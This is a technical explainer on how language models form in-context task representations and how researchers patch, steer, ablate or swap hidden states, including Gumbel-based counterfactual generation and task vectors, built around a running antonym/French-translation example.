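# In-Context Representations in Language Models: How They Form, and What Happens When They Are Edited or Swapped

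## Language models, prompts and hidden states

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A model that reads a few pairs of opposites will usually answer the next word with its opposite. If the pairs are English words and their French translations, the same model will translate the next word instead. Researchers noticed this ability in GPT-2, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), and it became widely known with GPT-3.

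Since the weights stay the same, the difference between the two cases must lie in the model's hidden states, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt. An in-context representation is a hidden state whose content depends on what the prompt has shown or defined. Anyone with a model's weights can record such a state, delete it, or overwrite it with a state from another prompt, which is why most experiments of this kind use open-weight models such as GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2.

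A small example will serve throughout. Take the prompt "big : small, early : late, hot :". Each pair is a demonstration, the final "hot" is the query, and the expected continuation is "cold". Now change two words: "big : grand, early : tôt, hot :". The query is the same and the expected continuation is "chaud". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, whose main tasks include both antonyms and English-to-French translation, write such a prompt as

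$$p = [(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N), x_q]$$

with $N$ demonstrations and a query $x_q$. In the example $N$ is 2, and the two prompts share every $x$ and differ only in the $y$s. Real experiments tend to give more demonstrations, often ten.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If every word and punctuation mark in the example counts as one token, each prompt has ten. The two prompts differ only at the third token ("small" in one, "grand" in the other) and the seventh ("late" and "tôt"). Given a prompt $p$, the model computes the probability $f(p)[y]$ that the next token is $y$, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. To write longer text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

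Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and each layer then adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Todd and colleagues write the update at a single position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of that layer's attention head number $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron. In the standard design the perceptron works on the state after the heads have made their additions.

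An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the states by learned matrices to get three vectors per position, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query of a prompt; the shared name is an accident of the field.) The head compares the query vector at the current position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

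$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and $W_O$ is a final matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The queries and keys determine which positions the head moves information from, and the values determine what information it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two choices are separable.

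The multilayer perceptron applies the same function, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ with a nonlinear $\sigma$, to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates perceptrons with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing information between tokens. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then rescales these scores into probabilities.

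In the example, both prompts end in a colon at position ten, so the embedding there is identical in the two runs. The perceptrons process each position separately, so the information that leads the model to predict "cold" in one run and "chaud" in the other must have reached the final colon through attention, either directly from the third and seventh positions or by way of the positions in between.

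Editing hidden states makes sense because the rule is additive. The state at any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and perceptrons below, and what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher can subtract one of those terms or substitute another, then let the rest of the computation run. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the formulas here omit, complicates this slightly.

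But the residual stream carries many signals at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that one perceptron layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream. A vector taken at the final colon will therefore carry a lot of information besides the task, possibly including the word "hot".

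Some recent models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. In the design described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, one matrix combines the streams into the layer's input, a second distributes the layer's output among them, and a third mixes the existing streams with one another before that output is added. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such designs. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2 all have a single stream, so findings about them may need to be tested again on models with several.

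### The induction circuit

The first mechanism researchers worked out for in-context learning is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues give the example of the sequence A B C A B, after which the likely next token is C. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in December 2021 in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, and named its second component the induction head.

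In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the current position. The state at C then encodes both that the token is C and that it follows B. In the second layer, the induction head at the final B forms its query vector from the current token. The query best matches the key at C, because that key reflects the preceding token, B. The head therefore attends to C, the token after the earlier B, moves C's identity to the final position and raises the logit of C. This mechanism works for any A, B and C. Elhage and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the heads behaved as predicted.

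The circuit needs two layers because one head must prepare the keys that another uses. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key. With this change, in-context learning improved sharply during the training of one-layer models, which does not otherwise happen.

Olsson and colleagues hypothesised more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever it attends to. Some heads that meet this definition have other abilities too. For example, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended across English, French and German versions of a sentence to the word whose meaning came next. Olsson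 and colleagues judged their evidence to be strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large ones.

How much induction heads matter depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, which shows how much context helps in general. Another measure is task accuracy on prompts like "hot :". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They used ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or, as here, to its average. In the models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy on demonstrated tasks little more than ablating random heads did, as long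 as a separate group, the function-vector heads, stayed intact. By the error-based measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest model, both groups mattered about equally for task accuracy, which may partly explain why work on small models pointed to induction.

The running example makes the result less surprising. At the final colon, literal induction makes the words that followed the earlier colons, "small" and "late", more likely. Both are wrong, and the correct answer, "cold", can't be copied because it isn't in the prompt.

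In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token. They gave models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list, such as translations or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, ablating these heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not impair verbatim copying, while ablating token-level induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense strings. A concept induction head could plausibly bring the meaning of "hot" to the final colon, but copying alone does not determine whether the model returns the opposite or the French word.

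Even plain repetition involves components other than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models, all with strong induction heads. In Pythia-70m, ablating the top induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, and ablating the perceptron in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

### Decodable, used, stored in one place

A researcher could collect states from the final colon of many antonym prompts and many French prompts, then train a classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Probes are usually linear, with the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. If the probe succeeds, as it very probably would, the task is decodable from the state, but this establishes little. Barez and colleagues note that a probe can rely on something merely correlated with its target, which here might be the presence of French words in the prompt. A state can also hold leftovers from earlier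 processing that no later layer uses. A representation is inert if a probe can decode its information but that information plays no causal part in the response.

Showing that a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing the state and observing the output. This test and probing can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of disagreement in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' states flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' states, but replacing those states no longer affected the prediction.

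*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result at a finer level of detail. The experiment split hidden states into features and ranked them by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight.

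There is early evidence that models use the last-token state to produce antonyms. Todd and colleagues averaged this state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a new word with no demonstrations. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time, so the average clearly affects the output but falls well short of replacing the demonstrations.

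The further claim that the information is stored in one place is the hardest to support, because models often carry the same information along several routes. Removing one copy may change nothing even if the model was using it, and an edit at one position may succeed even if other positions also hold the information. In the example, the task is present from the start at the third and seventh positions, which hold the demonstrated outputs. By the middle layers it may also be present at the final colon and at several positions in between. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong causal effect may still be only a small part of the mechanism.

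All three claims bear on whether replacing one context's internal states with another's makes the model write what the other context would have led it to write. To test this, a researcher records the state at the final colon of the French prompt and writes it over the corresponding state while the model processes the antonym prompt. The words "small" and "late" stay in the antonym prompt. A swap after the last layer must produce "chaud", because that state alone fixes the next-token probabilities, so the result is uninformative. The swap becomes informative at earlier layers, or when the French prompt ends in a different query, so that the copied state cannot simply contain the finished answer. If the model still writes "cold", the copied state may have no effect, or the later layers may have recovered the antonym task from the demonstrations, which the swap left unchanged.

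## How a representation is swapped and when the output is a counterfactual

Copying the state at the final colon of the French prompt into the antonym prompt is an example of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the state recorded in another. Researchers also add vectors to states, remove the output of single components, and swap only part of a state. All four edits change values the model computes during a forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into next-token probabilities, without changing the weights.

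### Four ways to edit a hidden state

Replacement takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it. The clean run processes the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to bring back, and the researcher saves its hidden states. The corrupted run processes a similar prompt with a different answer. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and position the researcher overwrites the state:

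$$h_b \leftarrow h_s$$

Here $h_s$ is the saved state from the source prompt and $h_b$ is the state the base prompt would have had at the same place. In the running example, the French prompt is the "clean" one and the antonym prompt is the "corrupted" one, although it contains no errors. After overwriting the state at the final colon, the researcher checks how far the logits of "chaud" and "cold" have moved. An edit can also span several layers. *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, overwrites the states in a contiguous block of layers with states from a differently framed version of the same question, then lets the model generate text as usual.

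Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these denoising and noising, and show that neither result implies the other. If later layers can also get the antonym task directly from "small" and "late", noising the state at the final colon doesn't change the answer, even though that state would have been enough by itself. If later layers need both the colon's state and the information from those words, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

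Steering adds a vector to the state instead of replacing it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls $v$ the steering direction and $\alpha$ the steering factor. $v$ can be a task's average state, like the antonym average in GPT-J, or the difference between two tasks' averages. The vector is added at a chosen layer, at one or more positions, and the usual measure is how often the model then gives the answer that fits the intended task. The sum still includes what the state already held, such as the meaning of "hot". With $v = h_s - h_b$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is exactly $h_s$, so replacement is a special case. With an averaged $v$, the result is not guaranteed to equal $h_s$, and a large $\alpha$ can push the state to values that no ordinary prompt produces.

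For an attention head with output $a_{\ell j}$, ablation sets

$$a_{\ell j} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{or} \quad a_{\ell j} \leftarrow \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output over a set of prompts, which the researcher records beforehand. The edit happens during a run on the intact prompt, and the measure is the resulting loss of accuracy or of the correct answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because an output of zero has no special meaning to the model. Both versions delete everything the head carries, including information about the language of the text or the format of the list. A patch from the French prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts, which makes it more precise but also blind to components that handle what the prompts share, such as the colons. Ablation can also understate a head's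 usual role, because other heads sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

The last operation exchanges only the part of a state that lies in a chosen subspace. In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, it is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where the columns of $P$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The product $PP^{\top}$ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. Imagine a state of just two numbers, the first for the query and the second for the task. The antonym prompt gives $(3, 1)$, and a French prompt with a different query gives $(-1, -2)$. Replacing the whole state yields $(-1, -2)$, so the information about "hot" is gone from that position. Exchanging only the second coordinate yields $(3, -2)$, the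 old query with the new task.

In real models, a piece of information rarely corresponds to single coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore defines the exchange as rotating the states, swapping some of the rotated coordinates, and rotating back. A researcher records both full states, inserts the mixture at the base prompt's position, and counts how often the model gives the answer the exchange should produce. The subspace may come from the difference between two tasks' average states, from a probe, or from distributed alignment search, which trains $P$ so that the patched output matches the intended answer. This training optimises the same output that the researcher later measures, and swapping a trained part of a state can even change the output more than swapping the whole state.

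### Measuring the effect

A raw change in logits is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda normalise it. Let $LD$ be the logit of "chaud" minus the logit of "cold". The normalised patch effect is

$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, then $E = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference.

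*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside this range, which happens when a patch overshoots or moves the output the wrong way. It also takes the absolute value of the denominator. Without that change, patches would score higher for making the model more wrong on prompts where its clean answer is already wrong.

The choice of metric can greatly change how large a patch's effect appears. If "cold" and "chaud" were the only two candidates, the three logit differences above would give "chaud" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. Normalised in the same way, the effect is 0.93 when measured in probability, compared with 0.75 in logit difference. Measured by accuracy, the patch succeeds completely because the top answer has flipped. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, because each component adds to the logits roughly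 linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used probabilities in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained small transformers from scratch on algebra problems whose symbols change meaning from one prompt to the next, and measured how much patching each head raised the probability of the right symbol. For verbatim copying, one head scored 0.91 and no other scored above 0.08, a gap so wide that the choice of metric hardly matters.

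Logit differences can also make a patch look partly successful when it has only disrupted the computation. If the disruption leaves the two words with equal logits, the difference is 0 and the formula gives $(0 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33$, even though the patch carried no information about French. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong one's merely fell.

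How a researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the result. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject for a related one with adding random noise to the subject's embedding. The peak effect of patching the multilayer perceptrons was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping tokens, as the running example does.

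### Controls

Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) made this comparison on MGSM, a set of math problems in many languages. Vectors built for each language reached 65.87% accuracy, compared with 62.43% for random vectors. The language vectors scored higher in 10 of 12 languages, but by a modest margin. One reason is that searching for the best layer, strength and position can adapt even a random vector to the task. For a fair comparison, the random vectors therefore need the same tuning as the real ones.

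One random vector is not enough as a control either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the kind of event that the open model OLMo would write next. Its random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at double that strength. When used to raise the rate, the intended direction still beat the random one by 23.70 and 33.88 points. But a comparison with no steering would have given the wrong effect size, and a different random direction might have shifted the rate by another amount.

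Another control, shuffling the labels, tests whether the edit carries the task or only the words or format of the demonstrations. The researcher keeps the same inputs and outputs but pairs them wrongly, as in "big : late, early : small, hot :", and repeats the edit with states from this prompt. If these states work as well as the originals, the effect did not depend on the correct pairing. The control is weaker for translation because the wrongly paired outputs in "big : tôt, early : grand, hot :" are still French, which alone may favour "chaud". For learned subspaces and probes, the equivalent control shuffles the labels before training, which shows how well the method can do when the labels are unrelated to the representations.

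Held-out prompts test whether an edit works beyond the examples that produced it. For instance, a vector averaged over prompts about "hot" and "big" should also work for other words. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied this test to a learned subspace that was supposed to hold the carry in written addition. The subspace took up about half of the state's dimensions in both versions of the model. Swapping it produced the exact expected answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. The rates on the tuning problems were 3.1% and 9.4%, so the swap was unreliable even there. This rules out that subspace as the carry's location, but it is only weak evidence that the model has no carry variable, because the probes and the swap are both limited methods.

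### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose an edit passes all these controls, and after it the model usually writes "chaud". If the model samples its text at random, this does not show that it would have written "chaud" in the original run had the state been different.

Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions. Association concerns what tends to occur together, such as a pattern in the hidden states and the answer "cold". Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes part of the system. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened instead of a particular past event. All four edits above are interventions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes a patched run with Pearl's "do" operator, the standard symbol for an intervention.

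A counterfactual, at the third level, reuses the random draws that produced the original output, while the second level allows new ones. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model's statement that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. A user changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue. With new draws, the continuation may thank the user for asking and end with a question, but the new draws cause this change of topic, not the word "purple". With the original draws, the continuation describes purple as the colour of lavender.

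*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal version. A causal model consists of equations and noise variables $U$, and once the noise is fixed, the equations determine everything else. Interventions and counterfactuals both change an equation, but an intervention draws new noise, while a counterfactual draws the noise from $P(U \mid V = v)$, its distribution given the text the model actually produced. This is difficult to apply to a language model because, as normally described, it specifies only token probabilities and no equation that turns noise into a choice of token.

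### Sampling as logit plus noise

The Gumbel-max trick supplies such an equation. For each candidate token $w$ at step $t$, draw an independent number $U_t(w)$, add it to the token's logit $\ell_t(w)$, and choose the token with the largest total:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\right]$$

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. This choice reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities exactly. With $Z = \sum_w e^{\ell(w)}$, the chance that token $m$ has the largest total is

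$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell(m)-x} \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{e^{\ell(m)}}{Z}$$

which is the usual softmax formula. Anyone looking only at the output could not tell this sampler from another one.

Suppose that an edit at the final colon changes the logit for "cold" from 2.0 to 1.4 and the logit for "chaud" from 1.5 to 1.9. With noise of 0.3 for "cold" and 0.5 for "chaud", the totals are 2.3 and 2.0 before the edit, so the model writes "cold". After the edit, the same noise gives totals of 1.7 and 2.4, so it writes "chaud". If the noise is instead 1.0 and 0.2, the totals are 3.0 and 1.7 before the edit and 2.4 and 2.1 after it, so the model writes "cold" both times. The edit and the original word are the same in both cases, but the counterfactual differs because the noise does.

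If these two words were the whole vocabulary, a fresh sample after the edit would be "chaud" 62% of the time. In the counterfactual, only 39% of the runs that originally produced "cold" would switch, while all the runs that had produced "chaud" would keep it, because the edit made that word more likely. Across both groups, "chaud" still appears 62% of the time, so the intervention and the counterfactual have the same overall rate but can give different outputs for individual runs.

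The noise used to generate a text is usually not stored. Ravfogel and colleagues sample plausible values for it from the observed text, using a procedure called hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, the observed token must have had the largest total of logit plus noise, so they first draw its total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$. They then draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the observed token's total. Subtracting the original logits from these totals gives the noise.

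In the example, $\log Z$ is about 2.47. Suppose the total drawn for "cold" is 2.3. The total for "chaud" must then be lower, say 2.0, and subtracting the logits gives noise values of 0.3 and 0.5, the first pair above. Another draw could give the second pair. The observed word restricts the possible noise values but doesn't determine them, so a single text has a range of counterfactuals. To generate one, the method adds the recovered noise to the edited model's logits at each position, and draws new noise for positions past the end of the original text.

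### Edited models and replayed text

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to examine how cleanly common edits work. Most of these edits changed a model's weights rather than its in-context representations. They used MEMIT, which changes a stored fact through a small update to the perceptrons, to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and to make a second copy place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also tested two kinds of steering, one for truthfulness and one for gender, and compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

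For each pair of models, the original model continued 500 five-word Wikipedia openings by up to 25 tokens, and the edited model then produced the counterfactual of each sentence. Few of these sentences were related to the edit, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT changed the sentences least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15% between the two versions. Under instruction tuning, for instance, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player. Small changes accumulate because each new token becomes part of the context for the next.

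A second test used 75 sentences that the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Some of those that kept Paris may resemble the noise pair (1.0, 0.2), where the edit raised the new answer's score but not by enough to change the output for that draw. Other details changed too. One original sentence said that a Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, and its counterfactual credited Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues read such changes either as side effects of the edit or as associations the model has between a city and the text that follows. The second reading seems natural here, since a museum in Rome would be unlikely to have the same founder. On that reading, requiring that only the location change is a demanding standard for running text.

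At the same time, Chatzi and colleagues developed a closely related method for changes to the text instead of the network. They don't have to infer the noise because they control the sampler from the start and save the state of its random number generator at every step. Reusing a single seed would not be enough because the edited input can have a different number of tokens.

In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. The experimenters changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and the model regenerated the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it matched word for word for a while, then diverged because the new name had shifted the token probabilities, and it ended with a reunion instead of a loss. In a larger test, the experimenters replaced a random token in answers to 2,000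 questions, twice per answer. For both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, continuations with the original noise stayed closer to the original text than continuations with new noise.

Later work applied the idea to other settings. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays an AI agent's decisions with the stored noise but a changed instruction. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from a reference text, in this case student writing, and uses it to control how closely a new version resembles the original. A researcher could do the same with an in-context representation by storing the noise, patching the state at the final colon, and replaying the generation.

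### What the noise model assumes

A language model's counterfactuals depend on the sampler as well as the probabilities. Another common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose "cold", "cool" and "chaud" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before an edit and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 after it, and the random number is 0.4. With the segments in that order, the edit changes the word from "cold" to "cool", but if "chaud" came second, the new word would be "chaud". The counterfactual would therefore depend on the arbitrary order in which the vocabulary is numbered.

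The Gumbel model avoids this and has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the output can switch to another token only if the edit increased that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Other noise models also have this property, so it is not enough to identify the Gumbel model as the right one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that only Gumbel noise yields the softmax probabilities if there are more than two tokens and the choice is always the largest sum of a logit and independent, identically distributed noise. They defend this form by its long use in models of human decisions, which is more a reason of convenience than a fact about language models. The method also matches noise to tokens by position, so if the edited text has an extra word early on, all later noise is matched to different places in the sentence. Chatzi and colleagues point out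 that stability is no longer guaranteed for samplers that consider only the most likely tokens, which many deployed models use, although their continuations stayed closer to the original with these samplers too.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole construction. On this view the random choice of a token is a basic part of the model, with no hidden noise to hold fixed. To find out what the model might have written under a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt:

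$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the original output $y$. Beckers regards stability as an optional bias towards the original text. In one of Beckers's examples, a model chooses evenly among 1,000 outputs under both prompts. Stability forces the counterfactual to equal the original output every time, while a rerun could give any of the 1,000. The Gumbel version also introduces biases beyond stability. In one three-outcome case, it assigns probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 where a rerun gives 0.4 and 0.6, and the observed output does not explain the difference.

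Beckers's proof covers changed prompts and leaves changes inside the network to later work. Extending the same view to the edit in the running example would give "chaud" a 62% chance even for a run that had produced "cold", compared with 39% under fixed noise. Experiments on the model's outputs cannot show which number is right, because both accounts predict the same outputs. Fixed noise is still useful for pairing texts, because it removes differences that come only from new random draws.

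Most studies of in-context representations do not hold the sampling noise fixed. They compare logits or probabilities before and after an edit, or take the most likely token each time. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that taking the most likely token does not produce a counterfactual for a text that the model sampled. If the model always writes its most likely token, there is no noise to hold fixed, and rerunning it with the edit does show what it would have written. Leaving the noise unfixed matters little for one-word answers such as "cold", because the researcher can see the whole distribution before and after the edit. It matters more for longer text, where two sampled paragraphs will differ even if the edit did nothing, so a comparison needs either many samples or shared noise.

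## Replacing the state at one token

To test whether the state at the final colon can replace the demonstrations, the copied state must not already contain the answer, and later layers must not be able to get a task from demonstrations in the receiving prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduces a procedure that meets both conditions. The paper uses the term "task vector" for the copied state, which is the residual-stream state at the last prompt token, taken at a middle layer and used to make the model perform a task without its demonstrations.

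### The dummy query

Hendel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model's response splits into two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is the query and $T$ gives the model's output. The step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ without using the query, and the step $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations. Under this proposal, the first $L$ layers at the last token carry out $\mathcal{A}$ and the remaining layers carry out $f$. The architecture doesn't force this split, because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query.

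To get the vector for French translation, the researcher runs the model on "big : grand, early : tôt, plum :" and saves the state at the final colon after layer $L$. "Plum" is a dummy query, unrelated to the word tested later. In a second run, the researcher gives the model only "hot :" and replaces the colon's state at layer $L$ with the saved vector. If the model now writes "chaud", the task, French translation, must have come from the vector, because the second prompt contains no French, while the meaning of "hot" must have come from the second prompt, because the word wasn't in the first.

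The dummy query rules out that the vector just carries the finished answer. The only answer it could carry is "prune", the French for "plum", which would be wrong.

The vector may still contain traces of the dummy query. To see how much this matters, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the task affects the vector more than the choice of demonstrations and dummy query does. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly.

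They chose $L$ by testing different layers on a separate development set. In LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer. This fits the two-step hypothesis, because in earlier layers the state at the colon does not yet contain the task information from the demonstrations. If the state is taken from too late a layer, it is already turning into an answer to the dummy query, and few layers remain to process the new query.

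### Accuracy without demonstrations

The 2023 experiments covered 18 tasks and seven models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The tasks included letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar, and facts such as capital cities, all with one-token answers. On average, models given only the vector and the query kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary demonstrations. With the query alone, their accuracy was 10–20%.

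These averages hide large differences between tasks and models, as a few of the individual results show:

| Model | Task | Query alone | Query and vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Antonyms | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
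| GPT-J | Next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-J | To lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 30B | First item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In LLaMA 13B, the vector restores most of the accuracy on both tasks of the running example. In the smallest Pythia model, it restores most of the accuracy on antonyms but less than half on French translation. LLaMA 30B can pick the first item of a list without any demonstrations, so its high score with the vector is weak evidence of the vector's effect. GPT-J names the next letter more accurately with the vector than with the demonstrations.

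For antonyms in GPT-J, the vector scored 0.68, far above the 0.243 that Todd and colleagues reached by adding an averaged state in the same model. The different word lists may explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that replacing the colon's state removes the old one, while adding to it does not.

### A vector that contradicts the prompt

In the basic procedure, only the vector specifies the task. To test whether later layers still rely on the vector when the prompt also contains demonstrations, Hendel and colleagues use a prompt that demonstrates task A and insert a vector from task B at the final token. The two tasks accept the same inputs but require different outputs. For example, if task A is to give the next letter of the alphabet and task B is to convert to uppercase, the correct output for "d" is "e" under task A and "D" under task B.

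The model usually followed the inserted vector when the demonstrations showed a different task. Given next-letter demonstrations, it produced the next letter with an accuracy of 0.92 without a vector, and the uppercase letter with an accuracy of 0.77 when the uppercase vector was inserted. Given demonstrations that picked the last item of a list, it picked the last item with an accuracy of 0.95 without a vector, and the first item with an accuracy of 0.78 with the vector for that task. Given demonstrations that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, it produced the past tense with an accuracy of 0.96 without a vector, and the gerund, as in "going", with an accuracy of 0.95 with the gerund vector. Hendel and colleagues do not name the model behind these figures.

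So after a vector is inserted at layer $L$, the later layers get the task mainly from it, even though they can still attend to demonstrations of a different task. In the running example, inserting a French vector into the antonym prompt should usually produce "chaud".

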